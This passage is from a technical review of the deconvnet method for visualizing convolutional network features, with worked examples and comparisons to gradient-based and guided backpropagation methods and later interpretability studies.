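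$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_n a_i(n)\,a_i(n+k)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }k=0\\0&\text{if }k\neq 0.\end{cases}$$

To check it, one shifts a copy of each filter by $k$ positions, multiplies it by the original and adds up the products over all filters. The sum has to be 1 when $k = 0$ and 0 for every other $k$.

Filters A and C from the worked example nearly pass together. Without a shift, each gives 2, for a total of 4, which halving all the weights would reduce to the required 1. With a shift of one position, A gives −1 and C gives 1, which cancel. Adding B changes the totals to 6 without a shift and −1 with a shift of one, so the three filters together fail.

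The effect is visible if one skips rectification and pooling and applies the transposed filters directly to the responses. With only A and C, the image (1, 3, 0, 2, 1) comes back as (2, 12, 0, 8, 2). The three inner pixels are four times the original, while the outer two are only doubled because each filter covers them at one position instead of two. With all three filters, the result is (0, 17, −5, 11, 1), which is not a multiple of the original even in the middle.

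Nothing in classifier training makes the filters meet the condition. To measure the effect, Tai and E built a small network with 12 filters in each of two layers. They used plain downsampling instead of max pooling, and an activation function with an exact inverse, so that any loss would come mainly from the filtering. With transposed filters, the image reconstructed from the second layer was worse than the one from the first. When they instead calculated separate reconstruction filters that satisfied a version of the condition for two sets of filters, they recovered the image almost perfectly from both layers.

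Rectification and pooling lose information that no filters can restore. In the worked example, filters A and B respond only to differences between neighbouring pixels, and C responds only to images with negative pixels. Making every pixel brighter by 10 would therefore leave all the pooled values and switches unchanged, so no computation on them could recover the original brightness.

The switches also don't reliably identify which responses mattered. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) points out that max pooling can select a position where the filter's response was zero or negative before rectification, as it did for C. It can also skip a position with a positive response if a larger one is nearby. According to this analysis, a deconvnet with max pooling cannot, in theory, recover its input perfectly, which might explain the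 texture-like artifacts in some projections.

For a single activation, however, an exact inverse would not obviously be more useful. Given a map that is zero except at one position, it would have to produce an image that excites the filter only at that position and excites no other filter in the layer. That image might have little to do with the photograph. The transpose instead follows the connections through which the photograph could have excited the unit. The projection need not reproduce the activation it came from. If the example network receives the projection (−8, 4, −4, 0, 0) as its input, $h$ is 24 instead of 4.

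### Limits that Zeiler and Fergus stated

Zeiler and Fergus stress that the projections are not samples from the model. A generative model describes how probable different images are, so one can draw new images from it at random. A convnet classifier only assigns labels to images. The deconvnet adds no probabilities, and it always produces the same projection for the same photograph and activation. A projection of a dog's face is therefore a pattern reconstructed from one real photograph, not the network's representation of a typical dog.

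The switches make each projection specific to its photograph. In his thesis, Zeiler describes the result as a small piece of the original image, with its structures weighted by how much they contributed to the activation. In the paper, he and Fergus write that it "resembles" such a piece. The paper's wording is more accurate because the program never copies pixels from the photograph. It builds the picture entirely from the convnet's filters, and the photograph affects only where the values are placed and how large the starting activation is.

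In the 2014 version, Zeiler and Fergus call it a general shortcoming that the method shows only a single activation, not a layer's joint activity. The classifier's decision depends on all 9,216 pooled values of layer 5, but each projection covers only one.

Adding up many separate projections would not solve this, because rectification depends on the total signal at each position. Suppose the worked example had a second unit $g=A_2$, which has the value 1. Projected alone, $g$ gives (0, 0, 0, 1, −1). Adding this to the projection of $h$ gives (−8, 4, −4, 1, −1). But if the program projects both units at once, the signals at $A_2$ are −4 from $h$ and 1 from $g$, which add up to −3. Rectification sets this to zero, so the joint projection is (−8, 4, −4, 0, 0), the same as the projection of $h$ alone.

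Some later descriptions differ in step 2. In Qin and colleagues' version, the program keeps the whole feature map of the chosen filter and sets only the other maps to zero. This shows every place in the photograph where the filter responded, but does not isolate the pattern behind a single response.

### Unpooling and "deconvolution" in current software

Deep-learning libraries now include functions for unpooling and transposed filtering, though these do not always behave as a deconvnet requires. PyTorch's *MaxUnpool2d* performs the unpooling in step 3, and its documentation describes it as a "partial inverse" of max pooling. MindSpore, another open-source library, has an experimental function that does the same.

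If two pooling regions share a maximum, PyTorch's unpooling function overwrites one value with the other instead of adding them. According to the documentation, results may vary between runs when positions repeat, and repeats are common in AlexNet because its pooling regions overlap. The user may also have to specify the size of the unpooled map, because pooling can shrink maps of different sizes to the same size. AlexNet's pooling, for example, reduces both a 55×55 map and a 56×56 map to 27×27.

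The function these libraries call "deconvolution" is the transposed convolution of step 5. PyTorch's documentation for *ConvTranspose2d* describes it as the gradient of a convolution with respect to its input. The documentation adds that the operation is not an actual deconvolution because it does not compute a true inverse, and refers readers to the 2010 paper on deconvolutional networks. MindSpore's documentation includes a similar caveat.

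Programmers mostly use the transposed convolution function as a layer with learned weights. Building a deconvnet with it requires copying in the convnet's filters unflipped, because the function already carries out the transpose and flipping them by hand would reverse every pattern. PyTorch adds a bias by default, which the user has to turn off, whereas MindSpore adds one only on request. Rectification is a separate step in both libraries.

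It is often simpler to run the backward pass used in training the convnet and change only the rectification rule. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) took this approach in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, which presents FeatureVis, a library for the MATLAB toolbox MatConvNet. The user can choose the rule for the deconvnet, plain backpropagation or guided backpropagation, a later combination of the two. A backward pass handles strides and image borders automatically, ignores biases and adds the signals at shared maxima. It normally also includes the derivative of contrast normalization, which a programmer has to remove to match the 2014 description.

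## What determines the projected image

Once training has fixed a convnet's filters, a projection depends on the rule for rectifying the signal on its way down, the switches recorded for the input image, and the unit whose activation is projected. Researchers later varied each of these and found that rectification and the switches had a large effect on how clear the pictures looked, while the choice of unit had surprisingly little influence near the top of the network.

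### The deconvnet compared with the gradient

In December 2013, a month after Zeiler and Fergus released their paper, Simonyan and colleagues showed that a deconvnet does almost the same calculation as backpropagation. Backpropagation is used in training, but it can also calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect an activation $h$. These derivatives, one for each colour channel of each pixel, form the gradient of $h$ with respect to the image and can be displayed as a picture.

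The proof takes the operations of a layer one at a time. The first on the way down is max pooling. A small change to the largest value in a pooling region changes the pooled value by the same amount, and a small change to any other value in the region has no effect. Backpropagation therefore puts the derivative at the position of the maximum and zeros elsewhere, exactly as unpooling does:

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial r_l}=U_{s_l}\frac{\partial h}{\partial p_l}.$$

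The convolution $z_l=W_l\,p_{l-1}+b_l$ is just as simple. Raising one input value slightly changes each response in proportion to the weight that connects them, and adding up the effects of all the responses on $h$ gives

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial p_{l-1}}=W_l^{\top}\frac{\partial h}{\partial z_l}.$$

This is the deconvnet's transposed filtering. The bias is a constant, so it drops out of the derivative, and the deconvnet ignores biases too.

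Only rectification differs. If a response $z_l$ was negative on the way up, the convnet set it to zero, and a small change to it cannot affect $h$. If it was positive, the change passes through in full. Backpropagation therefore uses

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial z_l}=\frac{\partial h}{\partial r_l}\cdot\mathbf 1(z_l>0),$$

whereas the deconvnet tests the sign of the signal coming down.

In the 2014 version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus themselves describe their method as similar to backpropagating a single strong activation, except that they rectify independently of the forward pass and skip contrast normalization. Skipping the normalization seems unimportant. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tried AlexNet with and without the derivative of the normalization step, and the images hardly changed.

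Neither the deconvnet nor the gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues is a special case of the other, because their rectification rules differ. Simonyan and colleagues slightly overstated the relationship when they concluded that their method generalizes the deconvnet because it can start from any layer, including the class scores, and not just from a convolutional one. A deconvnet can also start from a class score if the program transposes the weights of the fully connected layers too, as Mahendran and Vedaldi later did.

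One clear advantage of the gradient is that its values have a definite meaning. Each value is the rate at which the activation would change if the corresponding pixel changed slightly. Nobody has given such a definition for the values in a deconvnet projection.

### Three rules for rectification

The gradient and the deconvnet each apply one test at a rectification step. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, proposed applying both, and called the result guided backpropagation. If $z$ is the response on the way up and $\hat u$ the signal on the way down, the three rules are

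$$\hat r=\begin{cases}\hat u\cdot\mathbf 1(z>0)&\text{gradient}\\ \hat u\cdot\mathbf 1(\hat u>0)&\text{deconvnet}\\ \hat u\cdot\mathbf 1(z>0)\cdot\mathbf 1(\hat u>0)&\text{guided backpropagation.}\end{cases}$$

The small network from the earlier worked example shows what each rule removes. Its input is (1, 3, 0, 2, 1), and its unit is $h=A_1-A_2+B_1+C_1=4$. After unpooling, only four positions in the first layer carry a signal. The gradient values in the table are multiplied by 4 so that all three methods start from the same value.

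| Filter and position | Response on the way up | Signal on the way down | Gradient × 4 | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, second | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A, fourth | 1 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C, first | −4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Resulting picture** | | | (−4, 8, −4, −4, 4) | (−8, 4, −4, 0, 0) | (−4, 8, −4, 0, 0) |

Dividing the values shown by 4 gives the gradient, (−1, 2, −1, −1, 1). It implies that brightening the second pixel by 0.1 should raise $h$ by 0.2, and running the network on (1, 3.1, 0, 2, 1) does give 4.2. Dividing the deconvnet's picture by 4 gives (−2, 1, −1, 0, 0), which would imply a rise of only 0.1. So a pixel's brightness in a projection does not reliably measure how strongly that pixel affects the unit.

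Guided backpropagation leaves out both the fall in brightness that lowered $h$ and the silent filter C. It keeps only the gradient of $A_1+B_1$, the part of $h$ that the photograph raised. Springenberg and colleagues intended this to block signals from units that reduce the activation under study. In a deeper network, the method repeats the test for negative signals at every layer, so the final image is no longer the gradient of any simple part of the unit.

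Zeiler and Fergus tried the forward test, which passes the signal back through a ReLU only where that ReLU was active in the forward pass, and got much less clear pictures. With the switches in place, this test turns a deconvnet into ordinary backpropagation without the normalization step, so they were in effect comparing their method with the gradient. They reported the result only in a footnote to the 2014 version, without examples or measurements, but later work supports it.

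Mahendran and Vedaldi made the most systematic comparison. They combined four rectification rules (no test, the forward test, the backward test, or both) with two ways of unpooling (at the switches or at the centre of each region) and applied all eight versions to a photograph of a trilobite. The gradient gave a fuzzy patch. Every version that recovered the trilobite's edges used the backward test. Adding the forward test made the picture crisper, and using switches instead of central placement improved it slightly. They concluded that sharpness depends mainly on the backward test, then on the forward test, and least on the switches.

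Dropping negative signals in the backward pass probably helps by preventing cancellation. Many filters respond to the same edge, and the unit under study has positive connections to some of them and negative connections to others. The gradient adds the patterns of the first group and subtracts those of the second, so much of the edge cancels. With the negative signals dropped, the remaining filters that responded to the edge all add their patterns, and the edge builds up.

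Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to a known property of the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, or strength, and a phase, which fixes the position of its crests. If all the amplitudes are replaced with random numbers but the phases are kept, the image's edges remain recognizable. They suggest that the switches and signs are analogous to the phases, since they record where patterns lie and which side is bright, but not how strong the patterns are.

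The deconvnet's images are clear partly because it discards negative evidence, so a clearer image is not necessarily more informative about the network. In the worked example, filter C added a pattern whose opposite was in the photograph.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also tested how well the pictures locate objects, rather than judging them by appearance. They started from the highest class score, used the resulting picture to guess where the main object was, and passed this guess to GrabCut, a program that separates foreground from background. They used a benchmark of 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines. The score below is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by their combined area, in per cent. VGG-16 is a 16-layer convnet from Oxford.

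| Starting guess for GrabCut | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.1 | 56.3 |
| Both tests | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| Deconvnet | 48.3 | 48.2 |
| Fixed blob, no network | 46.3 | 46.3 |

The deconvnet's pictures were barely more useful than a blob that was the same for every photograph. They showed edges all over the image, whereas the two methods with the forward test emphasized the main object. The fuzzy gradient did at least as well as the combined rule's crisp pictures, apparently because GrabCut works better with a diffuse starting estimate than with a thin outline. Zeiler and Fergus instead started the deconvnet from convolutional layers, where an activation depends on only part of the image, so their projections could not spread over the whole photograph.

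In the same study, Mahendran and Vedaldi produced deconvnet projections that were less sharp than the ones Zeiler and Fergus published. They thought Zeiler and Fergus's modified AlexNet might be the reason, but could not obtain a copy to check.

### What the switches contribute

The switches carry nearly all the information that a projection gets from its photograph. AlexNet has 122,464 switches with nine possible positions each, so together they can hold up to 388,000 bits, or about 49 kilobytes, compared with 155 kilobytes for the uncompressed input image.

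Zeiler and Fergus tested how much these positions matter in January 2013, using the horse picture and the three-layer network from their paper on stochastic pooling. They chose positions uniformly at random, instead of favouring larger activations, in one, two or all three of the pooling layers, and printed 16 draws for each combination.

When switches were chosen at random with equal probabilities, almost all of the horse's structure disappeared, and the damage was worst when the lower layers were affected. One likely reason is that wrong switches in the first layer move each small edge separately, so neighbouring edges no longer join up, while a wrong switch in an upper layer moves a whole piece of the pattern intact. The first layer also has about four times as many switches as the second.

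The worked example shows how misplaced edges can cancel. Suppose the program ignores the switches and always unpools to the first position of each pair. The signal for filter A then lands one pixel too far left, on top of the signal for filter B. A adds (4, −4) to the first two pixels and B adds (−4, 4), so the bright second pixel vanishes. Only C's contribution remains, and the projection is (−4, −4, 0, 0, 0).

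The horse experiment has several limitations. According to the paper, unpooling used the positions picked during the forward pass. If this was also true when positions were picked with equal probability, the network passed randomly picked activations upward, and the third-layer maps were already damaged before the projection began. The result also comes from a single image, and the paper describes this version of the method without backward rectification.

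Better evidence came from a network without switches, which Springenberg and colleagues trained on ImageNet. It had 12 convolutional layers and used filters with a stride of 2 in place of max pooling. Its top-1 error was 41.2%, close to a single AlexNet's 40.7%, with less than a sixth of the weights. Without pooling, a deconvnet can work without a photograph, and every strong activation of a given filter produces the same picture apart from its position and contrast.

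In these pictures, the deconvnet produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no sharp, recognizable structure for higher ones. Springenberg and colleagues explain this by invariance. A unit in a low layer responds to more or less one pattern, which its filters are enough to reconstruct, whereas a higher unit responds to many different patterns, and without a photograph nothing determines which of them the picture should show.

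Guided backpropagation worked on the same network, because the forward test depends on the photograph and can replace the switches. Springenberg and colleagues then replaced the strides with 2×2 max pooling after training, which gave the deconvnet switches to use, but guided backpropagation still produced better pictures. This comparison was not quite fair to the deconvnet, since the network had not been trained with pooling, so they repeated it on CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet trained with max pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner results.

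Nie, Zhang and Patel, in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain mathematically why switches can replace the forward test. They consider one layer of many random filters, with random weights connecting it to the unit. Let $y$ be a patch of the photograph and $w$ a filter whose weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. The filters that respond positively to the patch all point to the same side as $y$. Their sideways components cancel on average, which leaves

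$$\mathbb E\big[\,w\cdot\mathbf 1(w^{\top}y>0)\,\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}.$$

Guided backpropagation adds up such filters with positive weights, so the sum looks like the patch, and the patches together look like the photograph. This requires both tests. Without the backward test, the weights have random signs and the sum is noise. Without the forward test, filters pointing away from $y$ cancel those pointing towards it, and the sum is again noise.

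A deconvnet doesn't test whether each forward response was positive, but max pooling has much the same effect. If four independent responses are each equally likely to be positive or negative, the largest is positive 15 times out of 16, so the switch nearly always marks a place where the filter's response was positive. Nie and colleagues checked this with 256 random filters and a photograph of a tabby cat. The deconvnet produced noise without pooling and a recognizable cat with it.

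This helps reconcile the horse experiment with Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding that switches improve sharpness only slightly. Their picture with central placement stayed clear when the program applied both tests, and the photograph could still affect that result through the forward test. A deconvnet gets information about the photograph only from its switches, so it depends on them much more.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also trained separate networks to reconstruct photographs from AlexNet-style features combined with the switches, with the record of which responses were positive, or with both. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches than with the record of positive responses, and using both reduced it by a further 15%. So the switches contain more information about the photograph, even though the rectification rule has more effect on how sharp a projection looks.

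### How much the chosen unit matters

Several later studies found that the picture can depend little on the chosen unit or on what the network has learned. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested the deconvnet by keeping AlexNet's switches for one photograph and starting from the most active unit, from another unit picked at random, and from a random mixture of all units. The pictures barely differed, especially when the projection started from the class scores. Nie and colleagues tested the deconvnet on 10,000 photographs. Switching between randomly chosen classes changed its pictures from VGG-16 far less than it changed the gradient, and a VGG-16 with random weights still gave a detailed picture of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested guided backpropagation but not the deconvnet. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer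 by layer from the top, and saw no change in the guided backpropagation pictures, which resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced part of this last result to a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code, which kept the guided pictures identical even after the early layers became random. With correct code, the pictures still hardly changed when only the later layers were random. Sixt and colleagues also tested the deconvnet on VGG-16 and another large network, and found that it too was insensitive to the weights of later layers.

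Learned weights in the lower layers do affect the projected image. In the experiments of Nie and colleagues, a VGG-16 with random weights reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, while the trained network kept only some patches, such as those containing edges. For guided backpropagation, they traced this selection to the convolutional layers. Randomizing the fully connected layers had almost no effect.

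A rough calculation shows why the backward test makes units hard to tell apart. Take two unrelated units whose weights are random. Their signals start with a cosine similarity of 0, where 1 would mean that one signal is a multiple of the other. Setting negative values to zero leaves two lists of non-negative numbers, which necessarily overlap. If the similarity before rectification is $\rho$, then afterwards it is

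$$\rho'=\frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)\Big).$$

Each rectification increases the similarity, and random transposed filters leave it roughly unchanged. Signals from two layer-2 units pass through one rectified layer on the way to the pixels and reach a similarity of 0.32. The similarity reaches 0.68 for two layer-5 units, whose signals pass through four rectified layers, and 0.81 for two class scores, whose signals pass through seven. If the gradient is used instead, the signals keep both signs and the similarity stays near zero. Trained weights are not random and the calculation ignores pooling, so the exact figures mean little, but the trend agrees with Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding that the pictures differ least for the deepest units.

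Researchers still disagree about how much to rely on the randomization tests. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, describe work by Binder and colleagues showing that a network with random upper layers tends to preserve the scale of its activations. The strongest lower activations therefore still dominate the picture, so a method can fail the test even if its output partly depends on the network. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary check because of such shortcomings. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts the result among the strongest empirical objections to guided backpropagation, and argues that a picture largely independent of the weights cannot by itself support strong claims about a model's reasoning.

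Zheng and colleagues interpret the pictures more favourably. They prove that, in a network with one hidden layer and many random filters, guided backpropagation and some related methods approximately reproduce the input image. They infer that the pictures show which input information the network uses, rather than how important each pixel is. Their theory does not cover the deconvnet, because their definition starts from the gradient's forward test and removes further terms.

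The choice of photograph also matters in Zeiler and Fergus's method, because they projected only the strongest activations of each feature map. If nine such projections all contain a dog's face, that is good evidence that the filter responds to dogs' faces, but much of it comes from how the photographs were selected. The deconvnet itself picks out the structure within each patch that caused the activation, and the tests cast doubt on whether it does this correctly for high layers. Zeiler and Fergus partly checked this by covering the structure shown in a projection, which lowered the feature map's activity. The doubts are weaker for layer 2, because a signal from there passes through only one rectified layer before it reaches the pixels, and the comparisons between units all started from layer 5 or higher.

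## What the projections showed in a trained network

Zeiler and Fergus trained their network, ZFNet, on ImageNet and then examined it with the deconvnet. The patterns they saw became more complex with depth, from corners in layer 2 to whole objects in layer 5.

### Nine activations per feature map

Zeiler and Fergus visualized a random selection of feature maps from layers 2 to 5. For each map, they took the nine strongest activations across the validation set and projected each one separately. They printed the nine projections in a grid beside a second grid of the matching patches from the photographs.

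A single projection shows one pattern that excites a feature map, but not which parts of the pattern matter. If it shows a brown dog's face turned to the left, the map might respond to brown fur, to faces turned left or to dogs' faces in general. Eight more projections showing dogs' faces in other colours and at other angles would make the last explanation much more likely. The features that all nine share probably excite the map, and their differences show some of its invariances.

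Nine pictures can also show that a unit responds to unrelated things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a layer-6 unit for which the older method of optimizing an image to activate the unit produced a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Restarting the optimization from different images often gave the same hybrid, so repeating it does not always separate the things a unit responds to.

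Later experiments confirmed that more examples help people predict what excites a feature map. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked participants which of two photographs would excite a feature map more strongly. Participants who had seen one strongly activating photograph chose correctly 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Those who had seen nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs chose correctly 91% of the time. Participants saw whole photographs, so the experiment did not test deconvnet projections.

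Zeiler and Fergus noted that the patches varied more than the projections. Their best example is a layer-5 map whose nine patches seemed to have little in common. The projections showed the grass in the background and not the objects in front of it.

The grass example is also some evidence that the deconvnet selects the relevant structure, because a method that just copied strong edges would have outlined the objects too. Zeiler and Fergus did not report covering the grass to see whether the activation fell.

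### From corners to whole objects

In layer 2, Zeiler and Fergus saw corners and combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had more complex patterns, mainly textures such as meshes, and one of its maps responded to text. The layer-4 maps varied more and were more class-specific, with one responding to dogs' faces and another to birds' legs. Layer 5 showed entire objects, including keyboards and dogs, in quite different poses. The projections also exaggerated parts that help tell classes apart, such as dogs' eyes and noses.

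Part of this progression follows from the architecture. Given ZFNet's filter sizes and strides, a layer-2 activation depends on only 27×27 pixels, too small an area for most whole objects, while a layer-5 activation depends on 139×139. But the architecture does not guarantee that the upper layers respond to anything a person can name, so finding dogs and keyboards there was more informative than finding corners in layer 2. "Entire objects" describes only some of layer 5, which also includes a feature map that responds to grass.

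Zeiler and Fergus named these patterns themselves. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, call this a major limitation of visualization research, because the interpretations are subjective and usually made by the method's inventors.

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to interpret units in a network with AlexNet's architecture. For each unit (here, one feature map), a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most strongly, reduced to the regions that contributed most to the activation. The worker named a common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes.

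The workers' answers support the order Zeiler and Fergus described. Simple elements and colours were more common in the lower layers, object parts peaked around layer 4, and objects were more common in the upper layers. But only about 60% of the units in each layer had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. The rest were harder to name, which readers can't tell from the examples Zeiler and Fergus chose.

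*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) measured how well the areas where a unit was active overlapped with labelled regions of photographs, a method that relied less on personal impressions. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, units matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of object part. Units two layers lower matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part. The matches could be loose. The unit for aeroplanes had an overlap score of 9%, where 100% would be a perfect match.

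### What the strongest activations leave out

Zeiler and Fergus displayed a random selection of feature maps, so the choice of maps is a minor concern. Borowski and colleagues found that people did only slightly better on feature maps picked for being easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of activations matters more, because nine photographs are less than 0.02% of the validation set.

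Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) show in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that the strongest activations can be misleading. Of the 60 images that most strongly activated one layer-6 unit in AlexNet, 59 showed monarch butterflies. But the test included 1,241 monarch photographs, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all. Even at the activation threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the images above the threshold showed something other than a monarch.

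Photographs of other things outnumbered monarchs by about 580 to 1 in this test, so a unit could strongly favour butterflies and still produce mostly false alarms. The unit may therefore still be related to butterflies, but the result shows that nine projections of butterflies would not justify calling it a butterfly detector. The same caution applies to Zeiler and Fergus's dog-face map.

Weaker activations also affect the network's decisions. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the units of a later convnet, ResNet-50, one at a time and measured the effect on its predictions for the 50,000 validation images. The 15 images that excited a unit most accounted for an average of 0.26% of its total effect, compared with the 0.03% expected if every image counted equally. Nearly all of the effect came from images that excited the unit less. One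 unit, for example, responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals.

People who study the strongest examples also have trouble predicting weaker responses. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated Borowski and colleagues' task with nine networks. Participants were right about 80% of the time when the test images were the most extreme available. In two networks, they also tried less extreme images, taking the stronger one from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though the stronger image still excited the unit more than almost all others. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) gives an example in which moderately activating images revealed a known bias in a model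 but the strongest images did not.

Despite these findings, researchers still use the images that activate a unit most strongly. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model, rather than a human, to judge whether one visual feature explains all of a unit's top 20 images.

A month after Zeiler and Fergus's paper, a team that included Fergus raised a different objection. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned whether single units are the right thing to examine. They formed random weighted combinations of AlexNet's units and found the images that activated each combination most strongly. These images seemed to have as much in common as the top images for single units. The team concluded that the meaning lies in a layer's activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

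They too judged similarity by eye. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites later work in which single units matched human concepts more closely than random combinations of units did. This weakens the objection, but a coherent set of nine images still isn't enough to show that a feature map has a special role.

### Covering the structure shown in a projection

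Zeiler and Fergus tested their method on three photographs by sliding a grey square across each one. They chose the layer-5 feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph and recorded its total activity at each position of the square. They also recorded the network's predicted class and the probability of the correct class.

| Correct label | What the projection showed | What affected the classifier |
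|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| Car wheel | Text on the car | Mainly the wheel |
| Afghan hound | Faces | The dog |

In all three cases, the map's activity fell sharply when the square covered the structure in the projection. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that this validated the projections in their other figures. In the 2014 version, they call the projections "accurate representations" of the patterns that excite a feature map.

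The test supports a narrower conclusion, that these three projections marked the right part of the photograph. A grey square hides everything beneath it, so the test cannot show whether the map responded to the face as a whole, its outline or its fur. A plain box around the same area would also have passed the test. Zeiler and Fergus reported no comparison with other maps. If covering the structure in one map's projection had lowered that map's activity but not another's, this would have been better evidence that projections are specific to their maps. Later studies doubted that specificity for the upper layers. All three examples came from layer 5, and Zeiler and Fergus do not explain how they chose the photographs.

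Covering parts of an image can also be used instead of the deconvnet. Zhou and colleagues made about 5,000 copies of each photograph, each with a small patch of random pixels in a different place, and recorded how much each patch changed a unit's activation. In the network trained on ImageNet, the area that affected a pooled layer-5 unit was on average about 70 pixels wide, although the unit could in principle respond to an area 195 pixels wide. The method measures effects on the unit directly, but it requires thousands of runs per photograph instead of one.

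*LINE* (2026) describes a more precise version of the grey-square test, in which an image generator removes a single object and preserves the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation almost to zero. This is better evidence that the object itself excites the unit, because a grey square can also cover the object's surroundings.

Zeiler and Fergus's test also showed that the strongest feature map does not always determine the classification. For the car, covering the wheel hurt classification the most, even though the strongest map responded to the text. For the Pomeranian, covering the dog's face while leaving a nearby ball visible changed the network's top prediction to "tennis ball".

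### How features developed during training

Zeiler and Fergus also followed randomly selected feature maps through training, which lasted 70 epochs, or passes through the training set. At eight points between epochs 1 and 64, they found each map's strongest activation across all the training photographs and projected it. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. Zeiler and Fergus took this as a reason to train networks until they fully converge.

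The timing is approximate, because Zeiler and Fergus displayed nothing between epochs 40 and 64. The display probably also exaggerates how much the upper layers were still changing. Zeiler and Fergus point out that sudden jumps occur when a different photograph starts to produce the strongest activation. If two photographs produce activations of 100 and 99, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order. In layer 1 the two would probably contain similar edges, so the picture would hardly change, but in layer 5 one dog might replace a quite different one.

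Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, found numerical evidence for the same order. They recorded the responses of all units in a layer during training and again at the end, using a fixed set of images to avoid the problem of changing photographs. They then found the weighted combinations of earlier and final responses that correlated best with each other, and averaged the correlations. In two networks trained on the small CIFAR-10 images, the lower layers generally reached their final form first, although the very top layers were an exception.

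Researchers have not agreed on why the lower layers stop changing. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) notes that these layers may have reached a good solution, or that the training signal reaching them may have become too weak.

### Shifted, scaled and rotated photographs

The 2013 version of the paper contains two experiments that Zeiler and Fergus left out of the 2014 conference version. Neither uses projections. In the first, they shifted five photographs vertically, scaled them and rotated them, all by varying amounts. They measured the distance between the features of the original and the altered photograph in layers 1 and 7, and recorded the probability of the correct label.

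Small changes to the input image had a large effect on layer 1 and a smaller effect on layer 7. For shifts and scaling, the effect on layer 7 grew roughly in proportion to the size of the change. The network's output was stable under shifts and scaling but generally not under rotation. An entertainment centre was an exception, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to its rotational symmetry.

The distances in layer 1 can be large even when its filters still find the same patterns, because a pattern that moves activates a filter at a different position. If the activations 0, 3, 0, 0 move one place to become 0, 0, 3, 0, the distance between the two rows is about 4.2, which is more than the distance of 3 between the original row and a row of zeros. The output may also be stable partly because the network was trained on crops from different positions in each photograph, though not on rotated copies.

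### Matching parts in five dogs

In the second experiment, Zeiler and Fergus asked whether the network implicitly matches the same part in different images, such as the left eyes of different dogs. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part of the face in each. If $x_i^l$ is the list of layer-$l$ features for dog $i$ and $\tilde x_i^l$ the list after masking, the change and the score are

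$$\epsilon_i^l=x_i^l-\tilde x_i^l,\qquad \Delta_l=\sum_{i\neq j}\mathcal H\big(\operatorname{sign}(\epsilon_i^l),\operatorname{sign}(\epsilon_j^l)\big).$$

The sign shows whether masking lowered a feature, raised it or left it unchanged, and $\mathcal H$ counts the features whose signs differ between two dogs. With four features, the signs (+, −, 0, +) and (+, −, +, +) differ in one feature, which is a mean of 0.25 per feature. A low score means masking the part had a similar effect on every dog. The table gives the published scores, which are means per feature.

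| Layer | Left eye masked | Right eye masked | Nose masked | Random parts masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.107 ± 0.017 |
| 7 | 0.068 ± 0.013 | 0.069 ± 0.015 | 0.069 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, masking an eye or the nose had more consistent effects than masking random parts, and Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network establishes "some degree of correspondence" between parts. The difference is clearer for the eyes than for the nose, whose score has a wider margin of error.

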